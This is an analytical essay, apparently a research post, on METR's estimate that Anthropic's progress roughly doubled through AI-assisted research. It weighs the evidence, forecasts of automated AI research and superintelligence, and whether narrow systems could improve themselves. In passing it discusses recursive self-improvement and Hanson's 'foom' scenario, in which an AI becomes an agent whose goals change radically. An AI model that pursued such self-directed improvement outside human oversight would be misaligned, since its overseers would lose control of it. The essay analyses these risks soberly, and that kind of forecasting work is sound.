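METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and published its assessment on 5 November. The work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people and included about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic supplied benchmark scores for unreleased models, along with data on training compute, algorithmic efficiency, headcount and spending on agents. METR took no payment, though it was allowed to use Anthropic's models for free.

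Most of the METR staff on the project came to believe that, as of October 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3 or 3 times, and the team still disagreed.

METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which each point stands for a fixed percentage rise in effective compute. Progress that is "twice as fast" on this index therefore squares the yearly growth factor in effective compute. If effective compute used to grow tenfold a year, it would then grow a hundredfold a year.

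### The bend in the line

METR estimates that Anthropic's index scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had given a figure of 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes unreleased models, three of which Anthropic finished training between July and October. Someone who saw only the public models could reasonably have concluded that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump and that progress otherwise continued at its old pace.

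METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 with other choices of method and data. Including models from all developers matters most, and lowered the estimated acceleration to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

METR also warns that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If a normal pace would have been a third faster than that baseline, a measured twofold acceleration would be only 1.5-fold. A company that is catching up with its rivals speeds up relative to its own past, even if the frontier advances no faster.

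Another objection, from Toby Ord, is that Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. Allowing for that jump, he estimates an acceleration of about 1.4. METR is confident that training compute did not start growing faster, but this doesn't fully answer Ord, because compute can grow steadily on average and still increase in large steps from one model to the next. A step just after October 2025 would make the later part of the line look steeper.

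As a rough estimate, if the earlier pace was 15 index points a year, the difference between 1.9 and 1.4 times that pace is about 7.5 points over a year. At 4.5 points for each doubling of compute, the Mythos run would have had to use about three times as much compute as the trend implied to account for that difference. That is possible for a single large run, and Anthropic could settle the question by publishing how much compute the run used.

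Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, replies that the index was never METR's main reason for its conclusion, but is the part of METR's reasoning that Anthropic left in. Rodriguez adds that Karthik Tadepalli, whose model of research tasks gave two separate conditions for acceleration, expected to cast doubt on the result but was convinced after checking it against public data.

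Anthropic's own August estimate was also close to two. In the public version of its risk report, the company stated that AI had not yet sped up research by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a factor above two plausible. METR used figures in the private version to calculate 1.97 for one indicator. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a factor of two, and Rodriguez reports that the company has since declared in a stock-market filing that this threshold has been crossed.

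The index includes only tasks that a program or an answer key can grade, a limit that better statistics can't remove. Epoch AI, which found an earlier industry-wide acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check. But METR notes that index growth has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects. Rodriguez gives the example of mathematics, where scores haven't accelerated much, yet AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

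### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but calls the number very uncertain. If the pace has gone from 1 to 2, AI would account for 0.8 of that increase, and Anthropic's pace without AI would be about 1.2.

The argument that AI is behind the acceleration rests partly on ruling out other causes. Training compute is not growing faster than before. A hiring spree, a new source of data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration, and METR thinks that causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025. But Rodriguez reports that such causes don't explain why the fast pace has lasted. The timing also fits, since the acceleration began at about the time Claude became able to write code on its own for hours. Staff told METR that AI mostly helps them with their research and rarely contributes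 on its own, though there were signs that this would soon change.

Timing alone is weak evidence that AI caused the acceleration. The 2024 reasoning models sped up progress across the industry through a new training method, and a second such method in late 2025 would have a similar effect. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whose work Naam describes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, but they leave open how much of it came from AI. Their finding and METR's could both be right, because money spent on running agents is an extra input and also pays for research done by AI. For self-sustaining acceleration, however, it matters a great deal whether better models produced the extra work or Anthropic bought more of it.

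METR also looked for bottlenecks and saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, training compute, experimental compute or data would prevent further progress over the next twelve months. Its view changed several times as more detailed information came in, and it says it is not confident in this finding. A shortage of experimental compute that grew worse as AI labour became cheaper might also take longer than twelve months to appear.

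Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public from METR's roughly 100-page report. It removed the detailed analysis of bottlenecks and most of the reasoning behind the 80 per cent figure. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement printed by ETV Bharat, he argues that explaining what drives the speedup would be commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. He promised an analysis by Anthropic "in the coming weeks".

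His second reason is somewhat persuasive, since METR worries that AI development is going too fast. But the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine them. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether they would have reached the same conclusion from the same documents.

### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much more. Ajeya Cotra is on METR's staff but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version. Her argument has four steps:

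1. Overall progress has doubled. This is METR's central estimate.
2. Progress comes from training compute and from better algorithms. Compute is assumed to grow at its old pace, so algorithms have to supply all of the increase, and they must improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 because the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are uncertain.
3. Finding better algorithms takes researchers' labour and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, in a formula where the pace of discovery is proportional to the square root of labour times the square root of compute. With experimental compute on its old path, tripling the pace takes nine times the labour, and doubling it takes four times.
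4. Faster discovery uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the speedup of labour has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. After several months, Cotra guesses, it has reached about ten.

To illustrate the second step, suppose effective compute used to grow tenfold a year, with chips and algorithms each contributing a factor of about 3.2. Doubling the pace of progress would mean a hundredfold rise in a year. If chips still contribute 3.2, algorithms must contribute about 32, or 3.2 × 3.2 × 3.2, which is three years' worth of algorithmic progress in one year. If algorithms had contributed two thirds of earlier progress instead of half, 2.5 years' worth would be enough.

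The result is very sensitive to the third step, which is an assumption about how research works. The table starts from different overall speedups, on the assumption that algorithms supplied half of earlier progress, and leaves out the fourth step.

| Overall progress | Algorithmic progress | Labour needed, equal weights | Labour needed, if labour has a weight of one third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3× | 1.6× | 2.6× | 4.1× |
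| 1.4× | 1.8× | 3.2× | 5.8× |
| 2× | 3× | 9× | 27× |
| 3× | 5× | 25× | 125× |

If Ord's 1.4 is right, researchers need to be only about three times as productive, which few people who work with coding agents would find shocking. If METR's upper figure of 3 is right, the required speedup is so large that something else must be contributing.

Cotra doesn't calculate the fourth step, and ten may be too low. In the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, the return to research is one, and research effort triples each year. With those values, four months at the faster pace would raise the range from 4–9 to 8–39. A speedup of 39 is hard to believe, so either the return to research is higher than one, or algorithms have not been improving three times as fast for that long, or some of the acceleration comes from elsewhere.

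Cotra compares a tenfold speedup to putting researchers in a bubble where ten days pass for every day outside. Matching that would take more than hiring nine more people for each researcher, because a team of ten rarely gets ten times as much done as one person. She notes that the tenfold figure is close to what Anthropic's staff report about themselves, though this agreement is only as reliable as their reports.

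### What researchers say about their own speed

In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic employees who used the most capable internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that this was double what staff had estimated a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treats the answers as very weak evidence because people put little effort into them and because individual productivity gains may not translate into equal gains for the company.

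METR had already objected to such numbers in its review of Anthropic's February risk report, where it criticised a staff survey for its sample size, coarse questions and framing (METR, 2026). When Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold productivity gain with Mythos, Redwood Research asked in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* exactly what the question had been and how long people had spent answering it. Someone who answers while thinking of a task that Claude finished in minutes leaves out the time spent on meetings, waiting and failed runs.

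Surveys of AI's effect on productivity have generally given higher estimates than field experiments, according to METR (2026), though it is hard to say by how much. METR's own experiment with experienced open-source developers in early 2025 found that AI tools made them about 20 per cent slower, although they believed the tools had made them faster. Those tools are long out of date. A follow-up that began in August 2025 should have shown the current effect, but more and more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. METR (2026) thinks this biases the measured speedup downwards, since the people who benefit most from AI are the most likely to refuse.

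The amount of code merged doesn't establish how much AI has sped up research either. In a note for METR (2026), Thomas Kwa shows that the eightfold rise in merged code at Anthropic is consistent with two different situations. AI may have made coding at least 23 times as fast while extra code is worth little, so researchers spend the time they save on other things, or it may have sped up coding much less while extra code is very valuable.

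In its November update, OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40 per cent of the team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30 per cent of its compute. If 60 people with agents get as much done as 100 without them, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive, far below the figure of 12 from Anthropic's staff. Part of the difference may be real, since Anthropic's staff were using an unreleased model. The question also covers only three months, and losing 40 per cent of its people would hurt a team in ways unrelated to output. Still, it is a more useful question than asking for a multiplier, because people may think harder about a trade, and the answers suggest a much smaller uplift than Cotra's argument needs.

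### Agents on real research tasks

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, thinks benchmarks have misled almost everyone about what agents can do. He uses data OpenAI and Google have published on tasks from their own research. In that data, agents succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks that would take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for unclear requests and faulty tools. Time horizons estimated from index scores are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

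An agent can fall short of 80 per cent reliability on work that takes a quarter of an hour and still finish many jobs that would take half a day. In OpenAI's update, agents completed 46 per cent of tasks of two to four hours on their own in October, up from 23 per cent in March, and 35 per cent of tasks of four to eight hours, up from 13 per cent. Success also depended on the kind of work, as agents succeeded in 79 per cent of cases at monitoring training runs but in 25 per cent at writing code for the systems that run models.

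Naam's data are therefore strong evidence against the idea that agents could soon work without people, but much weaker evidence against METR's finding. A researcher who gives an agent five half-day jobs and throws away three failures still gains a day's work, if the failures are quick to spot. The data also come from companies other than Anthropic. Naam blames Anthropic for this, because it has published nothing as detailed about how its agents perform on real tasks.

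Public discoveries could provide a check without company data. In August 2026 Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR examined records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms for signs that language models had raised the rate. But such counts are slow to show the effects of new models, and the models behind METR's higher estimate for Anthropic finished training only between July and October. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude from METR's tests of public models that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

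### Is the loop still below the threshold?

Cunningham and colleagues estimated that each index point adds about 9 per cent to research effort, while self-sustaining acceleration requires about 15 per cent. A doubling of the overall pace of progress is compatible with this estimate, because a loop of that strength would eventually multiply the pace by about 2.3 and then level off. In general, a loop of strength L multiplies the pace by 1 / (1 − L) if L is below one, the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. A doubling therefore requires an L of 0.5, and METR's range of speedups from 1.3 to 3 corresponds to values from 0.23 to 0.67, all below the threshold.

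The new self-reports don't push the average over the threshold either. A twelvefold gain reaches the threshold only if the newest internal model is at most 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, where the calibration starts. Claude Opus 4.8 was already 16 points above Sonnet, and the internal model is presumably better. The latest step is harder to judge. Reported productivity doubled between Mythos 5 and the newest model, which would exceed the threshold if the two were less than 4.5 points apart. At 30 points a year, twice a pace of 15, Anthropic gains 4.5 points in about two months, and the polls were a few months apart. So even these generous numbers put the latest step near the threshold or somewhat below it, and they treat labour as all of research effort.

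METR's report makes the estimate less certain for two reasons. First, the formula gives the speedup a loop eventually reaches, so if Anthropic's pace has doubled within a year and is still rising, the loop is stronger than 0.5. METR mentions evidence that some growth rates have recently increased further. Second, the calibration assumed a return to research of one. Progress this fast with a plausible speedup of labour suggests a higher return, which would lower the threshold.

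The evidence doesn't show that the loop has crossed the threshold above which Anthropic's pace would keep rising even if staff and chips grew no faster than before. But it has become easier to imagine that happening soon. If the loop stays below the threshold, the pace will remain at some multiple of the old one. We should learn more over the next year than we did over the last.

### Forecasts and what they predict

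Much of the apparent disagreement between forecasts arises because they predict different things. An automated coder writes software but leaves the research to people. An automated researcher also does the research, perhaps under supervision. Building a successor without people requires AI to make every decision that staff now make, including what to put into the next model. Forecasts of general AI or superintelligence concern abilities far outside AI research.

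| Forecast | Made | What it predicts | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, fast scenario | 2025 | Coding agents complete tasks that take a person more than a year | End of 2027 |
| OpenAI's target | Restated in 2026 | An automated AI researcher | March 2028 |
| Benjamin Todd's extrapolation | Late 2026 | Claude leads Anthropic's research | Mid-2027 |
| The same | Late 2026 | AI research close to fully automated, as a plausible outcome | End of 2027 |
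| Thomas Kwa's model | February 2026 | AI does 99 per cent of AI research and development | About 2032 |
| Cotra's "naive extrapolation" | November 2026 | Superintelligence, if the acceleration compounds | Within a year |
| Buck Shlegeris | November 2026 | Superintelligence, with a chance of about one in three | Within a year |

OpenAI's date is a goal the company set for itself, so it is weak evidence of what will happen. The target also doesn't specify how much of the research must be automated. An automated researcher that works on questions chosen by people would meet it, even if it never built a successor on its own.

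*AI 2027* is a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. METR has already found a research speedup that doesn't occur in the scenario until early 2027, as Rodriguez points out. In the scenario's darker ending, AI is superintelligent by the end of that year. But Naam calculates that the scenario overstates by a factor of more than 100 the length of real research tasks that agents can handle. The group has since revised its forecasts, and according to Naam its leaders still expect a takeoff fairly soon.

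Todd, the founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, extrapolated Anthropic's index of automation, according to the newsletter thezvi. The two published readings put the share of work led by Claude at less than 1 per cent in February and 26 per cent in August. A straight line through them reaches 50 per cent in February 2027 and 100 per cent a year later, while an S-shaped curve passes 90 per cent around the start of 2027. The forecast date therefore depends mostly on the choice of curve. Even at 100 per cent, people would still supervise all the work, so the index provides no evidence yet about whether AI could build a successor without them.

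Kwa's later date comes from an eight-parameter simplification of the AI Futures model, and he published it before any of the 2026 data on Anthropic existed. His target is also stricter than Todd's, and the last few per cent of research tasks may take as long to automate as all the rest, especially if they require judgement.

Many forecasts rely on METR's time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data, allowing for errors in the human completion times. The estimated doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At a doubling time of 131 days, that would move a forecast by about five months.

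The same arithmetic applies to Naam's objection, since a gap of 33 times is about five doublings. If horizons on real work also doubled every 131 days, the gap would delay any milestone by less than two years. Naam replies that horizons on real work are growing much more slowly, so the gap keeps widening. This claim challenges short forecasts far more than the gap itself does, but his evidence for it covers June to October at one company, a brief period for measuring a trend.

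Cotra's extrapolation also depends on the condition in her subtitle, that acceleration "compounds". In Rodriguez's description, two years of progress take one year, then the next two take six months, then three months, then six weeks. If the halving continued, progress would approach an asymptote within two years. If the pace instead settles at twice the old one, two years of progress will keep taking one year. METR's measurements are consistent with both scenarios, so the extrapolation shows what follows if the loop is above the threshold, but is not evidence that it is.

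Some forecasters changed their forecasts substantially after reading METR's report. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. He now says that he was seriously wrong and that superintelligence within one to two years has become much more likely. He had misjudged the size of the current speedup, which METR's report addresses directly. The superintelligence forecast also depends on the speedup continuing to grow and on skill at AI research leading to general ability.

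## Whether narrow systems could improve themselves before general ones exist

Many forecasts of superintelligence assume that an AI system that excels at AI research will soon excel at everything else. If that takes much longer or never happens, recursive self-improvement could begin in systems that are still poor at most human work. How likely this is depends on what "narrow" means, because people use the word to describe a system's training, its abilities or the progress it causes.

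A narrow system is one that developers build for a single domain. It can improve within that domain, as AlphaZero did at chess by playing against itself. But getting better at chess doesn't produce better learning algorithms, so AlphaZero's training method stayed as DeepMind had written it. A narrow system could improve its own training method only if its domain were AI research, and general-purpose language models now do most of the AI research that is automated. A narrow system that improves itself in this way is possible in principle, but there is little sign of one.

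A system has narrow abilities if it beats people at AI research but not at most other work, however it was trained. Some models already beat people at parts of AI research. Cunningham and colleagues report that recent models from Anthropic and OpenAI generally beat people on optimisation problems, even when the people had 8 to 40 hours, but that the models solved few complex debugging problems. A general-purpose model could plausibly become better than people at the rest of AI research before it caught up with them at most other work.

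Narrow progress means AI research accelerates while abilities in other fields don't. Cunningham and colleagues consider this more likely in the near term than an acceleration in all fields. It could happen for a while, but there are reasons to expect the acceleration either to end or to spread to other fields.

### Yudkowsky's seed AI

In 2002, Eliezer Yudkowsky described seed AI as an AI designed to understand, modify and improve itself. He argued that self-improvement brings little benefit until a system already has some general intelligence, so it can't replace the work of creating that intelligence. He also rejected the idea, suggested by the name, that a seed AI is a small, simple program that grows into an intelligent one.

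But he did not think the system had to match people overall. Optimising compilers, which turn programs into fast machine code, already did this better than most programmers because they are quick and never get bored. He also thought people were bad at programming because evolution had not prepared them for it, and compared a programmer to a painter with no visual cortex. An AI with something like a built-in sense for code might therefore program better than people while still being well below them in general ability.

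Yudkowsky sorted self-improving systems by what happens when they run out of improvements they can see. A compiler applies its fixed routines and stops. If it optimises its own code, it runs faster but makes the same changes, so a second pass gains nothing. A search program can go further, but each additional gain takes exponentially more computing. A more advanced system can always see many possible improvements, but programmers have to make it smarter before it can find new kinds. In the last stage he described, the system's own improvements sometimes make it smart enough to find new kinds without the programmers' help.

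Yudkowsky expected a young AI to begin by improving small parts of itself, using clear measures supplied by its programmers. AlphaEvolve's work on the kernels that train Gemini fits this description well. But the kernels make training more efficient without enabling AlphaEvolve to produce new kinds of ideas, so it hasn't reached the last stage.

Yudkowsky also allowed that general intelligence might not be necessary, since evolution produced intelligent animals without being intelligent itself, though it took a very long time. He still advised aiming for general intelligence first. In the mailing-list message *Re: strong and weakly self improving processes*, Yudkowsky (2006) wrote that many of his opinions had changed since 2002, so this early position may not be his current one.

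### Hanson's tool company

In a 2008 online debate, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), the economist Robin Hanson doubted that a small group with self-improving tools could overtake everyone else. He imagined a company called UberTool with a set of tools that help improve one another. It keeps the improvements to itself, uses each new version to build the next, and plans to emerge with costs so low that it can take over most industries.

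Hanson agreed that tools can improve one another and that this contributes to economic growth, but he said that bursts of rapid mutual improvement usually end quickly. By his count, at most three in human history had a large and lasting effect on the growth rate of the world economy.

His main example was Douglas Engelbart, a computer pioneer who set out in 1962 to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. Engelbart understood the most important invention of his century earlier than almost anyone, and his team was skilled. Yet the tools didn't make the team extraordinarily productive, even at improving the tools. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up.

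Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky replied that the key factor was "recursivity", or how quickly a competitor can use its output to improve its own further work. He thought this explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team didn't. Hanson wasn't sure he understood the concept, and didn't see why AI systems should gain a greater advantage than human teams with tools.

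Engelbart's failure is only one case, and his better tools did not change his engineers' brains. If the researchers in an AI laboratory are themselves AI, an improvement can make them more capable. A laboratory with thousands of agents might also produce many of the small insights itself. Hanson's observation therefore seems a weaker argument against rapid progress in AI research than in medicine or manufacturing, where the small insights come from people who treat patients or run factories.

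*Robin Hanson asks why not wait on AI risk* quotes Hanson's later argument that a runaway system would require innovation to be much "lumpier" than it has been in the past. Progress would have to depend on one or two huge discoveries, whereas the leading machine learning systems were close to one another in ability and improving gradually. This argument concerns whether one system could leave the others behind. Innovation wouldn't need to be lumpy for several laboratories to accelerate together by copying one another's methods.

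In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears* (2023), Hanson puts the probability of the full scenario he calls "foom" at much less than one per cent. In that scenario, an AI finds a far faster way to improve itself, one that works across a very wide range of tasks and over many orders of magnitude. The AI also becomes an agent with its own goals, which change radically as it grows. An acceleration confined to AI research could happen without a method that works across a wide range of tasks, an independent agent or any change of goals, so Hanson's figure is not an estimate of how likely it is.

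### Drexler's automated development

Eric Drexler took general AI agents out of the centre of the story. His 2019 report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, *Reframing Superintelligence*, argues that AI can speed up its own development without any system that rewrites itself. The argument has three steps:

1. Suppose that advances in AI will gradually automate and speed up every task that people do.
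2. The parts of AI research and development that people still do are tasks of this kind.
3. Advances in AI will therefore gradually automate and speed up all AI research and development.

Drexler imagined a collection of services in which one might propose designs, another run tests and another monitor the finished product. Each could be narrow and stable, but together they could develop new services, including services for AI development. The collection would have general intelligence, although no single part needed to. In his 2018 EA Global talk *Reframing Superintelligence*, he described agents as products of this process, not its core, and called the process the short path to superintelligence.

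The three steps don't show that AI research would be automated first, because the opening assumption covers every human task and the same reasoning therefore applies to accountancy. Drexler gives a separate reason to expect an early effect. In 2019 people still had to define the range of designs that a program searched, and he expected this to continue for some time. But even narrow automation could greatly speed up the testing of human ideas, and the gains could then help automate more of the research.

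In *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years*, Drexler (2023) revisited his 2019 report. He had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but large language models showed that one general technology could translate, write code and answer medical questions. He also thought that general agents might be easier to build than he had believed.

Current practice resembles much of what Drexler described. Developers still adapt general models to particular jobs with extra training and instructions, and laboratories now divide work among copies of the same model, which write code, review it and monitor other copies. But these are general-purpose models given narrow jobs, so today's laboratories are poor evidence that a collection of truly specialised systems could do the same.

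### A loop that needs only narrow capabilities

Cunningham and colleagues express the question as a condition on growth rates. They divide AI capabilities into narrow ones, which are useful for improving AI algorithms, and broad ones, which are useful for work across the economy. Better algorithms raise both, but only narrow capabilities help to find the next improvement.

With staff and computing power fixed, algorithmic efficiency accelerates if

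φ + (response of improvement to narrow capabilities) × (response of narrow capabilities to efficiency) > 1

As before, φ is the direct effect of past efficiency gains on further improvement. The condition doesn't include broad capabilities, so the loop would run just as fast even if the system were useless in a hospital or a law firm.

For broad capabilities to accelerate too, they must keep responding to better algorithms. Call the response the pass-through, meaning the percentage rise in broad capabilities for each 1 per cent rise in efficiency. The condition is then

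(the sum above) + (percentage change in the pass-through when efficiency rises by 1 per cent) > 1

Economists call the added term a superelasticity because it measures how an elasticity changes. It is zero if the pass-through stays constant, in which case broad capabilities accelerate whenever efficiency does. It is negative if better algorithms help less and less with other kinds of work.

If the first sum is 1.1 and the added term is −0.2, efficiency accelerates, but the total for broad capabilities is only 0.9. The table gives every quantity relative to its starting value.

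| Doublings of efficiency so far | Growth rate of efficiency | Pass-through | Growth rate of broad capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.41 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

After ten doublings, efficiency grows twice as fast as at the start, and broad capabilities grow half as fast. Broad capabilities are still improving, but someone who watched only ordinary work would think AI progress was slowing down. If the added term were −0.05, the total would be 1.05 and both would accelerate, broad capabilities more slowly.

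The pass-through could fall if today's methods are enough to surpass people at optimising algorithms but other fields lack the right data. Cunningham and colleagues find this plausible because computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation tasks. Their best guess is that the added term is close to zero for capability as a whole, because scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen steadily with each doubling of compute. These scores are weak evidence about broad capabilities because benchmarks mostly contain tasks that are easy to grade.

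They call the clean split between narrow and broad a strong simplification. A more realistic narrow acceleration would cover many tasks that are easy to check, including much of mathematics and most programming. It would affect the economy, but very unevenly. In their example, old mathematical puzzles are solved and computational chemistry produces new materials, while messier fields progress slowly.

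Revenue can strengthen the self-improvement loop by paying for more chips. If better algorithms stopped improving the products that most customers buy, a laboratory would have to rely on investors or sales of coding tools to pay for more computing power.

### Growth spurts

An acceleration can also be narrow inside AI research. Training a model involves many algorithms, and AI will help with some more than with others. Cunningham and colleagues consider a system with two necessary parts whose computing costs add up. Since efficiency is the inverse of cost, the total efficiency A follows the rule

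1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Here A₁ is the efficiency of a part that AI can't improve, and A₂ is the efficiency of a part that it can. Suppose they start out equal, so each part takes half of the computing.

| Rise in A₂ | Rise in total efficiency | Effect on A of a further 1 per cent rise in A₂ |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.5% |
| 10-fold | 1.82-fold | 0.09% |
| 100-fold | 1.98-fold | 0.01% |
| Unlimited | 2-fold | None |

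If one part of a system accounts for half its computing costs, making that part ten times more efficient less than doubles the efficiency of the whole, and no improvement to that part can more than double it. This is Amdahl's law again, applied to computing costs instead of working time. A feedback loop can therefore be strong enough to accelerate progress at first, then weaken because each improvement to the part leaves less to gain from the next.

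Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. For an invented example, let φ be 0.4 for the part that AI improves, and suppose that a 1 per cent rise in total efficiency improves the models enough to speed up work on that part by 1 per cent. If the part takes up a share s of all the computing, total efficiency accelerates as long as

0.4 + s − (1 − s) > 1

which means that s must be above 0.8. The first s appears because a gain in this part raises total efficiency only in proportion to its share. The subtraction accounts for the share shrinking as the part gets cheaper.

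If the part accounts for 95 per cent of the computing at the start, total efficiency grows at an accelerating rate until it has risen fourfold, when the part's share has fallen to 80 per cent. Growth then slows, and total efficiency can never rise more than twentyfold. Someone with data only from the early stage would see real, self-sustaining acceleration and might easily extrapolate it much too far.

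A spurt can also end because the part being improved approaches a natural limit, as kernels do. Another can start if AI becomes good at improving the part holding the system back. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making models less expensive to run or getting more out of an existing model, and less with new network architectures. AI progress might then come in a series of spurts, each ending when the easily checked work runs out.

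### Why AI research might come first

AI research is unusually well suited to AI. Many tests finish within minutes or hours, whereas a new drug needs years of trials. The experiments run on a company's own computers and need no patients, factories or outside permission. Failed experiments usually do no harm beyond the cost of the chips.

Models can also learn from the enormous amount of code on the internet and from a laboratory's own systems, which record the changes its researchers tried and what happened. Few other professions leave such a complete record in a form that a model can read.

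AI laboratories also have good financial reason to train agents for AI research before training them for, say, running a school. Customers pay for programming tools, so much of the skill that a laboratory needs for its own work can also be sold. An agent that speeds up research also helps the laboratory build everything else it sells.

AI does not need to do all the research for the self-improvement loop to accelerate. In Tadepalli's model, people always keep some share of the research tasks, but an intelligence explosion can occur if that share shrinks fast enough and the supply of AI labour grows fast enough. A system with obvious gaps in its abilities could therefore drive the process if those gaps kept closing.

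### Why it might need general ability

That proviso is a problem for the idea of a narrow system. People first give up the tasks that have clear tests, which leaves mostly research judgement. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested lacked this judgement. If it requires broad knowledge and common sense, a system can keep closing the gaps only by becoming more general.

Cunningham and Manish Shetty compare AI research to picking apples. AI can pick only the apples below a certain height, so adding more AI of the same ability soon yields little. Cunningham and colleagues list such diminishing returns as some of the best evidence against acceleration, and say that many people have informally observed them when agents work on algorithms alone. Further progress requires AI that can solve harder problems, and nobody knows whether training on easier ones produces that ability.

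The history of AI is also evidence against narrow systems coming first. Neural architecture search never expanded beyond designing network architectures, whereas the systems that now do much of AI research were trained on text about almost every subject.

The success of general-purpose models is good evidence that broad training helps, but it doesn't show that a system must surpass people broadly before it can improve itself. A model may need to know a little about everything to become excellent at one thing. Drexler made a similar point in 2023 when he wrote that "generality facilitates specialization". This success is therefore strong evidence against a narrowly trained system that improves itself, but only weak evidence against a general-purpose model that surpasses people at AI research alone.

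If AI systems became good at AI research first, whether their other abilities stayed behind would depend on what the laboratory rewards. Unlike chess, AI research produces systems that do other things. If a laboratory kept only changes that made models better at medicine, law and office work, successful research would improve those abilities. Progress would stay narrow only if the changes that passed the laboratory's tests mostly helped with code and mathematics, which is plausible when those tests are the cheapest to run.

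Limited data could also keep self-improvement narrow. Cunningham and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data, such as better filtering of web text and expensive material for later training. AI can make and check its own programming exercises, but it can't easily produce new facts about how patients respond to a treatment. A narrow system looking for higher benchmark scores might remove this limit by finding a method that learns from very few examples, or one that lets a model keep updating its weights while it works. Cunningham and colleagues note that narrow progress could then quickly become broad.

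The most plausible version of "narrow first" begins with a model that has broad knowledge but uneven skill. It surpasses people at the parts of AI research that are easy to check, which speeds up progress in software and mathematics before it does much for other work. For the acceleration to last, the model would probably have to improve at judgement too. Better judgement would probably be useful in many other jobs, although an AI might develop good taste in machine learning experiments that was worthless anywhere else, as some human experts do.

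### Observations that would tell the cases apart

Faster progress on a single index can't show whether the acceleration is narrow or general. METR's finding about Anthropic's pace concerns well-specified tasks, so it is consistent with either.

| Possibility | What researchers would find |
|---|---|
| A specialist can improve itself | A model trained mainly for AI research matches a general-purpose model that used the same compute, and its successors keep getting better at research without help from a general model |
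| A general-purpose model surpasses people only at AI research | It beats experienced AI researchers on whole projects, including the choice of question, but loses to experts in other fields who have the same time and tools |
| Acceleration is confined to AI research | Efficiency grows faster and faster, while each doubling brings smaller gains on work that is hard to check |
| Acceleration is a temporary spurt | Most gains come from a few parts of the training process, and those parts take up a shrinking share of the computing |
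| Acceleration is general | Gains on hard-to-check work speed up along with gains in code and mathematics, in models that nobody trained specially for those tests |

These tests have to measure ability, not adoption. Hospitals and law firms may take years to use a model that could already help them, so flat productivity figures wouldn't mean that its abilities were narrow. A better test would give each new model real tasks from several professions and have experts judge the results without knowing whether a person or a model did the work. Such tests are slow and expensive, which is one reason there is so much less evidence about broad abilities.

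The comparison also has to cover several generations of models, because one model being better at code than at medicine shows only that its abilities are uneven at that point. To find out whether the pass-through is falling, researchers need to know how much each gain in efficiency adds to coding ability and to medical ability.

### How the warning signs would differ

In a general acceleration, products would improve quickly in one profession after another, companies would change how they hire, and failures would happen in public. People outside the laboratories, including governments with no access to laboratory records, could see these warnings.

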